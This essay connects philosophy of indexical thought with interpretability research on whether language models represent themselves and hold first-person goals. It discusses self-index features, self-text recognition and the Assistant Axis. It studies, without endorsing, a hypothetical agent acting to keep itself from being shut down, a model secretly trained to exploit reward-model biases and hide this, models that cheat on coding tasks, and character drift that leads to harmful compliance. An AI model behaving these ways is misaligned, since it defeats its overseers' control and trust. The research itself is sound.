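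Millikan never has to check the context to know whom "@RM" refers to, because the name occurs only in her own head. Perhaps all human brains use the same inner symbol for their owners. God, or someone who could read brains, would then have to note whose head the symbol was in to know whom it referred to. But the owners don't read their own symbols this way, so Millikan says the symbol would not be an indexical for them.

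Researchers with a concept dictionary are in the position of Millikan's brain reader. They can use the label "refers to the system in which this feature is active" to find the referent, and the label can be correct even if agent-7 never applies that rule itself. If Millikan is right, though, the label leaves out what makes the feature first-personal. A feature could refer to the system it is in without affecting what that system does.

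### The cat and the dog

Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?* that no mind that works by computation can use inner indexicals to solve Perry's problem. He starts with a simple reasoning mechanism that adds "Y" when it finds the representations "X" and "if X then Y". To do this reliably, it has to detect that the X in both is the same. More generally, it must not treat two symbols as the same if they have different contents, or it will draw conclusions that don't follow. Ball calls the kinds of symbol that the mechanism can tell apart "computational types".

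Suppose a thinker has an inner symbol THAT, which refers to whatever it is looking at. It looks at a cat and stores "THAT is a cat", then looks at a dog and stores "THAT is a dog". If both occurrences of THAT have the same computational type, the mechanism should derive that something is both a cat and a dog, a mistake people don't make. If the occurrences have different types, the mechanism avoids this mistake, but then the thinker seems to have two symbols for two animals, like the names "Anna" and "Bill", and it is unclear why anyone should call them one indexical.

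A possible repair is to record when the thinker formed each symbol. "It is raining NOW", stored at noon, would then combine only with other thoughts stored at noon. Ball answers that NOW together with a record of the time works just like a name for noon, so the combination no longer depends on context.

Millikan also thinks there is no inner "now", but in her view the thought needs no such record. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. Likewise, when the professor thinks that the meeting is now, the time of his thought represents the time of the meeting. If he has the time wrong and thinks the same words again later, he has a different thought, just as moving the dot for Chicago makes a different map.

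Ball concedes that his argument doesn't directly rule out an indexical "I", because a person's inner "I" never changes referent during an inference. But he argues that Perry's cases about "now" and "I" look like a single phenomenon, so it would be strange if only one involved an indexical. He also asks what could show that his thoughts about himself share a semantic rule with other people's thoughts about themselves.

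Two copies of a language model, agent-7 and agent-8, may run from the same file of weights, in which case a feature has the same connections in both. If the feature refers to agent-7 in one and to agent-8 in the other, the simplest explanation seems to be a single rule that it refers to whichever agent it is running in.

### Binding features to the right things

Ball's concession about "I" also fits people better than language models, because a model reads the "I" of many speakers in one text. A feature for first-person pronouns could be active both where agent-8 writes "I wrote the file" and where agent-7 writes "I checked the log". If the model could rely only on the features, it would be liable to conclude that one agent did both.

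The same difficulty, which researchers call the binding problem, arises whenever a feature recurs at several positions. The network has to keep track of which features belong together. Without binding, according to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), it has only an "indiscriminate bag of features".

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a duck and a capybara. If the network represents a scene by adding a duck direction to a capybara direction, a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck. A network can avoid this by transforming each direction according to its role before adding:

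r = Ax + By

Here x is the vector for the animal on top, y is the vector for the one underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices. As an invented example, let "duck" be (1, 0) and "capybara" be (0, 1). Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) whichever animal is on top. If A instead puts x in the first two of four numbers and B puts y in the last two, the duck on the capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the capybara on the duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

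A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably find two duck features, one for each role, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. If a labeller called both "duck", the dictionary would lose the distinction between roles that the network had kept. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss networks that bind two things by giving them the same arbitrary tag. Because the tag has no meaning of its own, perhaps no verbal label would fit it.

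There is now good evidence about how language models do this. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. They then ran the model on a second list, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the end of the second text into the same place in the first, and looked at how the answer changed. Three hypotheses about what the activation carries predict different answers:

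| What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer on the first list |
|---|---|
| A position: "the second pair" | jam |
| The name in the question: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself: "pie" | pie |

The models used all three. In longer lists, with twenty groups of three items each, Gemma-2-2B relied on position for groups near the beginning and the end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about a fifth of its answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. A model of the process that combined all three mechanisms agreed 95 per cent with the language models' next-word probabilities.

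So a network can reuse a feature at many positions without confusing cats with dogs, because its reasoning depends on both the feature and information about what the feature belongs to. Ball could accept this and say that the computational type is the combination of the two. The entries in a concept dictionary are then not computational types, and one entry can cover cases that the network treats very differently.

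Adding features for the missing information may be hard. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes, which measure an activation along a fixed direction, are not enough to detect binding, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast that separating them this way might take exponentially many dimensions. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also measures activations along fixed directions, so it might have the same weakness.

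Still, Ball's argument leaves open whether networks contain something like an indexical. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the present speaker's emotion and for the other speaker's. These representations are "relationally indexed", meaning that whose emotion they concern depends on who is speaking. This looks like a rule that takes a context and gives a referent, applied within a single system. The network needs further information to reason safely with such a representation, but so do people who hear the word "I" in a crowded room.

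### Goals without a symbol for the self

Both "@RM" and a feature labelled "me" are symbols for the thinker. Perry argued in *Thought without Representation* (1986) that a thinker can sometimes do without such a symbol. He imagines people who live in a place called Z-land, never travel, and never hear about anywhere else. When one of them says "It is raining", the others close their windows. The statement is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no word in it stands for Z-land. Perry calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent of the statement. The Z-landers don't need to represent Z-land in thought either, because all the weather they learn about and prepare for is there.

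The self can be left unrepresented in the same way. When someone sees a cup and reaches for it, their vision gives the cup's position relative to them, and the arm that moves is their own, so they don't need to represent whose eyes and arm these are.

Millikan reaches a similar view at the end of her paper. She suspects that even "@RM" is usually unnecessary, because her intentions guide nobody's actions but her own. She compares these intentions to the dance a honeybee uses to direct other bees to nectar. The dance gives the direction of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of it stands for the hive or the sun, and no change to the dance could make it about the moon instead.

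For an even simpler case, suppose a kitchen and a bedroom have identical thermostats set to 70 degrees. A complete dictionary for either one might contain just "below 70" and "heater on". Neither label mentions a room, yet the kitchen thermostat keeps the kitchen warm.

If an electrician connected the kitchen thermostat to the bedroom heater, the bedroom would heat up whenever the kitchen got cold. The thermostat would go through the same internal states, and both labels would still be accurate. But the thermostat regulates its own surroundings only if the sensor and the heater are in the same room, and the dictionary doesn't record whether they are.

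A draughts program shows how this could happen with something more like a goal. Suppose the program receives two lists, the pieces of the player to move and those of the opponent, and chooses the move that gives the player to move the best chance of winning. Its dictionary might include "the player to move can capture" and "the player to move is winning", but nothing that identifies this player with the program. When it plays White, it plays to win for White only because other software runs it on White's turns. If the operators ran it on every turn, it would play to win for White and for Black alternately, using the same features.

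A language model may still need a symbol for itself in some cases. The thermostat can do without one because its sensor responds to only one room. A central controller that received readings from ten rooms would have to record which reading came from which room. Agent-7 is more like the central controller, since it learns about itself from logs and messages that also describe other agents. It could have a goal about itself without a symbol for itself, but it could hardly have used a log entry about job 4412 to serve that goal without somehow connecting the entry to its own job.

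### Adding the wiring

If the thermostat's dictionary lacks the connections, perhaps the remedy is to record them too. Researchers can do part of this for language models with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the model's output.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to make one, using Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that handles images and text. Each layer of such a model has attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict this second part's output from its input, using a few active features.

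They then run the model on a prompt and hold the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed at the values they have there. With these fixed, each feature's effect on a later one becomes a simple multiplication:

weight from s to t = eₜ · (J dₛ)

Here dₛ is the direction that feature s adds to the activation, the matrix J describes how this addition changes on its way to the layer of feature t, and eₜ contains the weights that t applies to its input. The contribution of s to t on this prompt is the strength of s times the weight from s to t.

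In an invented example, agent-7 is about to halt its job, and its "me" and "culprit" features are both active at 4. If the weight to "halting a job" is 0.5 from "me" and 0.75 from "culprit", they contribute 2 and 3, which together account for that feature's strength of 5. The dictionary showed only that the three features were active together. The graph shows that "me" helped to bring about the halting, which is part of the causal role that Millikan thinks matters.

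A full graph is too large to read. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps only the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the output, and the connections that account for 95 per cent. Researchers then usually group the remaining features and label each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate this step.

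Graphs also contain gaps. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, adds nodes for whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. These nodes have effects but no labels. Each graph explains a single feature, such as "cat eyes", at one place in an image and one step of generating it.

For first-person goals, holding attention fixed is a more serious limitation. Language models use attention to retrieve bound information, such as what goes with Ann. A graph can show what the model retrieved, but not why it looked where it did. So the graph could show that "me" and "culprit" both contributed to the halting without explaining how the model connected them, even though agent-7 discovered exactly this connection.

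A graph also covers only one prompt, but a causal role includes what a state would do in other circumstances. If agent-7 always calls itself by name in the prompts that researchers choose, the graph for a goal about agent-7 might look the same as the graph for a first-person goal.

### From output to action

An attribution graph ends with next-token probabilities, but a token doesn't halt anything. In an AI agent, other software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. When the text contains a command, the software carries it out on some computer. All of this happens outside the network, so it isn't among any feature's causes and effects in the graph.

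Suppose agent-7 writes "halt job 4412". The command specifies the job, so it would have the same effect if agent-8 wrote it. If agent-7 writes "halt the current job" instead, the software has to look up which session the text came from and which job belongs to that session. Two copies with identical activations would write the same words and stop different jobs, because the software supplies the number. In this case, the step from "whoever is acting" to a particular system happens entirely outside the network.

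As with the thermostat, someone could connect the parts wrongly. If the software sent agent-7's commands to agent-8's session, "halt the current job" would halt agent-8's job, even though agent-7's features and the graph of their connections had not changed.

So even with an attribution graph, a concept dictionary is still an incomplete record of a first-person goal. But the missing part is in software that people wrote, which is probably much easier to understand than the network for anyone with access to the code.

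### Describing a role from outside

Suppose researchers have recorded all of this and summarise it as follows: signs that the system containing this state is about to stop cause the state, and the state leads to actions that keep that system running. The summary contains no "I", and anyone can check whether it is true of agent-7. It would not be true of an agent-8 that worked to keep agent-7 running, because agent-8 would respond to threats to a different system. If a goal's causal role makes it first-personal, then researchers can describe what makes it first-personal.

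Ball doubts that any one role belongs to all and only the thoughts that people express with "I". An intelligent coral that can barely move might think "I am hungry" and do almost none of the things that hungry people do. Ball also imagines a being that never gets hungry but has a parasite. When the parasite needs food, it moves in a way that feels to its host like hunger. The host thinks "the parasite is hungry" and eats. The role of this thought is much closer than the coral's to that of a person's "I am hungry", even though the thought isn't about the thinker.

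The coral example is a good objection to the view that a single detailed role must fit all possible thinkers. Researchers who compare copies of one model don't need a role that general. The parasite example is more worrying, because an AI agent might protect itself only for the sake of some other program that depends on it. But the roles in Ball's example are similar only while the parasite stays in its host. If it moved to a new one, the being would no longer have a reason to eat, while a hungry person still would. A role that includes such possibilities still distinguishes the two thoughts.

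Another objection is that a description of a role, however detailed, is not a first-person thought. As with the screen of features, agent-7 could read the whole summary without realising that it was about itself. But this doesn't show that the researchers have left out a fact about agent-7.

The objection would be stronger if a system could have the whole role and still have no first-person thoughts. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes a roughly similar claim about introspection, the way people know their own mental states. She criticises a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She objects that this account makes introspection far too common. A heating system in which several thermostats monitor their rooms, adjust to each other and send reports to the owner's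 phone also monitors and regulates itself, but nobody thinks it introspects.

Zakharova also discusses an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, who asked a language model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model sometimes succeeded by judging the style of text it had just written. She points out that anyone else could have made the same judgement from the same text. It makes sense to ask whether the system with the high temperature is that model or another one, but a person who feels hungry can't wonder in this way whether somebody else is the hungry one. She suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than text from other models.

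Her arguments count against a very thin description of the role, but they don't support the conclusion that no description could be enough. Most of what she thinks is missing is causal. She asks for information that could only be about the system that receives it, and for psychological states that cause later ones in the right way. An outside observer could in principle describe both. The exception may be a condition she takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, that the thinker must have a concept of itself. If Millikan is right about what such a concept is, even having one is a matter of how an inner name connects with action.

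A first-person goal also doesn't require introspection. A chicken doesn't have to know anything about its own mental states to peck at corn. Agent-7 might have misidentified itself when it looked up its job number, but that doesn't matter much either, because Perry could have been wrong about whose sack was torn and his thought "I am making a mess" would still have been first-personal.

Zakharova's remaining argument is more relevant to a goal such as "that I keep running". She follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who observes that different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation, and that only the written record connects those steps. She concludes that nothing in current models persists in the way a subject of thought must. Agent-7 could still act to prevent a shutdown, but it might be preserving a written record that any copy of the model could continue. An accurate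 description of the role would have to mention this.

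## What have researchers found inside language models that looks like a self?

If only the written record connects the steps of a conversation, a language model has to identify from that record which parts are its own. Agent-7's record, for example, contains its own commands, messages from agent-8 and reports from the operators. Several groups have searched models for internal states that distinguish these sources, and for other states that seem to concern the model itself.

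A state that looks like a self might describe the model, as the label "AI assistant" does, mark a message or a word as the model's own, or affect what the model does. It might do some of these without the others. Lingens read his own biography without recognising himself in it, and a network could mark its own messages without the mark affecting what it does.

### One text in three roles

Chat software gives a language model the whole conversation as a single text, with a header naming the role before each message. System messages contain the operator's instructions, User messages come from the person, and Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues used these headers to change a message's apparent source without changing its words. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, such as a list of entries on a ledger page, and left out "I", "you" and the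 names of the roles. They then presented each one as an Assistant, a User and a System message and compared the resulting activations in 25 open models from 14 developers.

Each text gives three distances: D_AU between its Assistant and User versions, D_AS between Assistant and System, and D_US between User and System. The distance ratio for the Assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

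R_A is small when the User and System versions lie close together and the Assistant version lies far from both. R_U and R_S are the corresponding ratios for the User and System roles. In an invented example, the User and System versions are 2 apart and the Assistant version is 6 from each. Then R_A = 2/6 ≈ 0.33, while R_U and R_S are both 6/((6 + 2)/2) = 1.5. If all three versions were equally far apart, each ratio would be 1.

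One of the ratios will almost always be the smallest, so Li and colleagues required R_A to be the smallest at a given layer for at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts they had set aside for testing. They say a model has a "self-index" if some layer after the first third of the network passes this test, either on the message itself or at the point where the model begins its answer. Thirteen of the 25 models have one. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, R_A was the smallest at all 64 layers for every one of the 75 texts.

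The self-index also affects what a model predicts inside the message, before anyone asks it anything. If δ is a small difference between two activations at the last layer, the predictions for the next token diverge by about

½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Because δ appears twice, a difference three times as large should cause about nine times as much divergence. In models without a self-index, changing a message from User to Assistant typically had less than half the effect of changing it from User to System. This is useful evidence, because these models had also been trained on a format that marks the assistant's turns, so such training alone doesn't produce a self-index.

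Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message: the AI assistant, the user or the system. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you", meaning itself, a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for either alternative. Seven models did, and all seven have a self-index. Six more have a self-index but didn't recognise their messages. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the thirteen is

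C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, although some are closely related. The standard for recognition is also lenient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b labelled as its own 97 per cent of the messages it wrote and none of the others, but LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for only 17 per cent of the messages it wrote and up to 5 per cent of the others.

### Removing and adding the self-index

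To find out whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognise their messages. They tested one of these models both with and without written reasoning, which makes seven set-ups. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. They then changed an activation x to match another activation y along these directions only:

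new x = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

The columns of B are the eight directions, so xB lists how far x extends along each. Suppose, for example, that activations have two numbers and the only direction is (1, 0). If the Assistant version of a text is (5, 2) and the User version is (1, 3), the edit changes the Assistant version to (1, 2), taking the first number from the User version and leaving the second unchanged.

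When the researchers gave Assistant messages the User values, the rate of "you" fell to 7 per cent or less in all seven set-ups. When they gave User messages the Assistant values, every set-up became more likely to claim to have written a message that was supposedly the user's. This second effect varied widely, closing 9 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of message in Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash and more than the whole gap in one of Xiaomi's models. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edits also did not damage other abilities, since the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers with at least 93 per cent accuracy.

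These edits change what a model says about a message. Li and colleagues also used a guessing game to test whether the self-index matters when nobody asks who wrote anything. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other tries to guess it. A message such as "I'm the setter for this game" appears as either an Assistant message or a User message. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it is the setter, and make a guess if the user is. The "I" is the same in both cases, so the model has to connect it with the right speaker and act accordingly.

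Li and colleagues used two versions of the instructions. They left out any model that couldn't play properly before the edits, including two that nearly always acted as the setter even when the user had claimed the role. The remaining models acted as the setter when they had claimed the role themselves, but not when the user had. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often these models acted as the setter after each edit.

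| Model | Instructions | Self-index removed from the model's announcement | Self-index added to the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | first | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | second | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | first | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | first | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | second | −100 | +20 |
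| GLM-5.3-Flash | first | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | second | 0 | +66 |

No edit had the opposite of the predicted effect, and random edits changed the role in at most 2 per cent of games. But in several rows only one of the edits had much effect. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B always kept the role of setter after the removal edit, although the same kind of edit had stopped it from claiming its messages as its own. Presumably it can identify whose announcement it was in some other way. The results for gpt-oss-20b are the most convincing, because both edits changed its role in a third or more of the games under both sets of instructions.

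### "Mine" or "the assistant's"?

The self-index concerns which role a message has in a conversation. It is not a goal, since a model could have it without having any goals about itself. Li and colleagues found the eight directions by comparing Assistant and User messages, not by using a concept dictionary, so their results don't show that a sparse autoencoder would find the same directions, or what label a labeller would give them.

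The self-index can also depend on small details of formatting. The chat format of Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier Assistant message but not before other messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The self-index remained on the message text at only nine of the 64 layers, all early. Without the block but with reasoning switched on, the model still identified 63 per cent of its messages as its own. Hiding the extra formatting made less difference to the two gpt-oss models, whose figures fell from 77 to 61 per cent and from 97 to 94 per cent.

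Li and colleagues reply that their edits can make a model claim a User message as its own, although User messages have none of this formatting. They add that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index although their formats add nothing to Assistant messages. But neither model recognises its own messages, and all seven models that do recognise theirs have formats that add something. Google's Gemma-4-31B is a better counterexample. Its format adds nothing, and it failed the main test, but it did recognise its messages when the conversation began with a user request. So extra formatting can't be the whole explanation, though it seems to be a large part of it in Qwen3.8-27B.

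Li and colleagues compare the self-index to the way animals tag the signals they produce. A singing cricket, for instance, suppresses its response to its own chirps. The cricket's tag comes from the act of singing, whereas the model's comes from a header that anyone with access to the conversation could write, which seems like an important difference. In the main test, the self-index appeared even though none of the models had produced the texts.

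This suggests the label should be "the assistant's", which describes a role in the conversation, rather than "mine". The two labels would differ for a system that knew a message was the assistant's but didn't know that it was the assistant. A chat model normally has no chance to make this mistake, because it writes all its replies as the assistant. It may not need the further thought "I am the assistant", just as the people of Z-land don't need to think about where it is raining. In the guessing game, marking the announcement as the assistant's was often enough to make the model play the assistant's part.

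If Millikan is right that an inner name is first-personal because of its connection with action, then the self-index partly functions as "mine". But it does so for whatever is currently playing the assistant. If the operators moved agent-7's conversation to a different model, the new model would probably mark agent-7's earlier messages as its own, much as an actor who takes over a part halfway through treats the character's earlier lines as his.

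### Text that the model really wrote

*Know Thyself? (2025)* tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing among each other's texts without relying on a header. Most did worse than a model that always answered "not mine", which would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. When the models had to name which model had written a text, they did little better than guessing.

Earlier studies had found clear signs that models recognise their own text. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about this ability to how researchers present the task. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. The models either judged whether a single text was their own or picked their own from a pair. The texts appeared either in a User message or as earlier Assistant messages.

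Accuracy was higher with two texts than with one, and higher in User messages than in Assistant messages. With a single Assistant message, it was close to chance. The self-index might explain part of this. If an Assistant header makes a model treat any text as its own, the header doesn't help the model tell which of several Assistant messages it wrote, and might hide differences in style that would help.

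Much of the apparent recognition also seems to come from judging quality. St. Amand and colleagues used nearly the same prompts to ask the models which text was better. When a model compared two texts, its preference for its own text accounted for 61 to 89 per cent of the variation in how well it recognised that text, depending on the kind of task. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

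A model that reasons "this is good, so I wrote it" is relying on a flattering description of itself. It is in roughly the same position as Quintus would have been if he had concluded, correctly but only by luck, that he was the war hero because the hero's deeds seemed worthy of him.

Quality probably doesn't fully explain these results. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated how models would do against others with the same public rating, 21 of 23 scored above 50 per cent when comparing two texts inside a User message. Recognition can also affect what models do. Three models trained to recognise their own writing in one format also came to prefer it more often, by a median of 25 percentage points when comparing two texts. The training could also make a model rank its own answers higher when judging AlpacaEval, a standard instruction-following test.

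An older experiment shows that changing whether a model claims to have written a text is easier than enabling it to recognise its own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct (2024)* describes a direction in the activations of a small model from Meta. With the best settings, adding this direction made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model deny every text, whether a human or the model had written it. The direction therefore controls something like "I wrote this", but this result doesn't show that the model's claims are accurate without the intervention.

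Whether a model says it meant a word may also depend on what it was computing before the word appeared. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unlikely word into one of Claude's replies and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if the researchers had added the word's concept to Claude's activations at earlier tokens, Claude tended to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

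The word appeared in an Assistant message every time, so its role in the conversation can't explain the difference. Claude's answer seems to have depended on whether its earlier activations had made the word likely. This is closer to the cricket's tag than the self-index is, because it concerns how the word was produced and not just where it appears. But the effect was on what Claude said about the word, and saying "I meant that" is very different from having a goal.

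### Names that a model knows

None of these experiments used a labelled dictionary. One of the best studies that did is *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which examined two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

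They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that separate the two groups, and scored each feature by

score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To find features that worked for every kind of entity, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The top-ranked feature was active on invented names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown". Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for known entities, which was active on "12 Angry Men" and "LeBron James".

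Both features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused to answer nearly all questions, including where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it supplied a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the network attend to the name, as they would otherwise do to retrieve facts.

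The label "unknown entity" doesn't mention the model, but which entities are unknown depends on the model, since one trained on different data would have learned different names. A fuller label would be "the system in which this feature is active can't recall facts about this entity", which has the same form as the explanation of "me" as a rule for finding its referent. Yet the network doesn't seem to need a symbol for the system, because the feature can help it search only its own memory.

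Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature was more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This suggests that the feature tracks what the model had a chance to learn rather than how obscure a name is in general, though the titles may simply have looked unfamiliar. The researchers also warn that a model could have this kind of self-knowledge without having any other.

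These features are probably the closest a published dictionary has come to first-person content without "I". They connect a fact about the model's own abilities with what it does next. But they are more like beliefs than goals. A system with the goal of not misleading people could use them to decide when to refuse, just as Perry's belief about the sack served his existing desire not to make a mess.

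### The assistant as a character

To find features that are active when a model talks about itself, Templeton and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and noted the most active features, leaving out those also active for a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits.

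The list may only reflect the stories that people tell about AI, even though it looks alarming as a description of Claude. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could use the feature for emotions when explaining that it has none, and the feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. They warn against inferring malicious goals or self-awareness from these features. The list contains descriptions that someone might apply to Claude, but it doesn't show which of them Claude applies to itself.

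Researchers had more evidence about another feature, which is active on dialogue and on the idea of an assistant. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude stopped answering as an assistant and replied more like a human. So this feature has some influence on which character the model plays.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied that influence in three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, from a gamer to an oracle, with five sets of instructions and 240 questions for each character. After discarding answers that didn't fit the character, they averaged the model's activations over the rest. They did the same for the model's normal behaviour and defined

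Assistant Axis = average when behaving normally − average over the other characters

Along the direction in which the characters varied most, the normal Assistant was within 3 per cent of one end of the range, near evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other end.

Moving a model's activations away from the Assistant changed what it said about itself. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger, it normally still called itself Qwen and said it was a language model. After the intervention, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When it was told to act as an economist under the same intervention, it said it was born in São Paulo.

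The model kept using "I" throughout but described itself differently, much as Heimson uses "I" normally while believing that he is Hume. Since the model can stop describing itself as the Assistant and still speak in the first person, the Assistant Axis can't be what makes its statements first-personal.

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis in models not yet trained as assistants. When they pushed such a model towards the Assistant end and had it continue the phrase "My job is to", it more often described supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant. These descriptions therefore seem to come mainly from helpful people in the training text, and the idea of being an AI probably came later.

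The axis does affect behaviour beyond self-description. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about whether the model is self-aware, tended to move the activations away from the Assistant end, and models in that region were more likely to comply with harmful requests. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far an activation h extends along the axis v:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

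If v has length 1, the minimum τ is 2 and h·v is −1, the formula adds 3v, which raises h·v to 2. If h·v is already above 2, nothing changes. Applying the formula at several layers in two of the models cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign a dangerous character, with little effect on tests of ability. The axis therefore describes a character and is strongly linked to action, but a model could take on the character without having any goal about itself.

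### Reactions that stay out of the reply

The assistant might also affect how a model processes other people's messages. A study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), examined this with a method that gives every direction a word as its label, without a labeller. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to an activation h affect the activations at the last layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word in the model's vocabulary is

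scores = WJh

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into predictions. A high score means that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say the word at some point. Such a dictionary has an entry for "I" like any other word in the vocabulary, but a high score on it shows only that the model is disposed to say "I".

The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version from before its training as an assistant. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. While the trained model was still reading this sentence, its top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The earlier version's top words included "pain", "now" and "feels", although its eventual reply was similar. The researchers say the trained model had acquired the assistant's "point of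 view". However, the words describe the user's situation, and they reflect the assistant's point of view because they are its reaction to that situation.

A test of the model's preferences comes closer to separating first-person from third-person content. The researchers had Claude choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" in capitals scored far higher than it did when they started the reply with the preferred option, a false statement of fact, or an obviously wrong choice for somebody else, such as a campaigner for cheap food voting to raise prices.

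"BUT" therefore seems to mark a conflict with Claude's own preferences. The comparison is imperfect, because the choices for other people were plainly mistaken, unlike Claude's. None of the comparisons described Claude's preferences in the third person, so the result would also fit a conflict with "what Claude prefers", whether or not the model identifies itself as Claude.

The conflict also had little effect on behaviour. In 88 per cent of cases Claude argued for the option it had earlier rejected, and it never switched back to defend the other one. In the cases with false facts or mistaken choices for other people, by contrast, it almost always corrected itself or stopped. So the model didn't act on the preference that looks most clearly like its own in this study.

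The researchers also examined a model whose developers had secretly given it a goal. It had learned to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the list contained "reward" and "bias" next to "ai", "assistant" and "bot". "Reward" and "bias" never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

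This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read goals from labels, because the words appeared when nothing in the conversation suggested them. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. The list also doesn't show how "assistant" and "reward" are related, so it would fit either a model whose goal is reward or one that merely associates assistants with being rewarded.

Another group of models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were most active when the researchers made the reply begin with "I". The researchers suggest that the disposition to cheat might be tied to the model's identity. But "I" at the start of a reply often introduces what the speaker is about to do, so it may just bring up words about the plan.

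Some of what models say about themselves does not depend on a separate self-representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that Claude's descriptions of what it was like to be itself became flatter and more mechanical when researchers suppressed the most active of these word directions. Suppression had the same effect when Claude described someone else's experience in an imagined scene.

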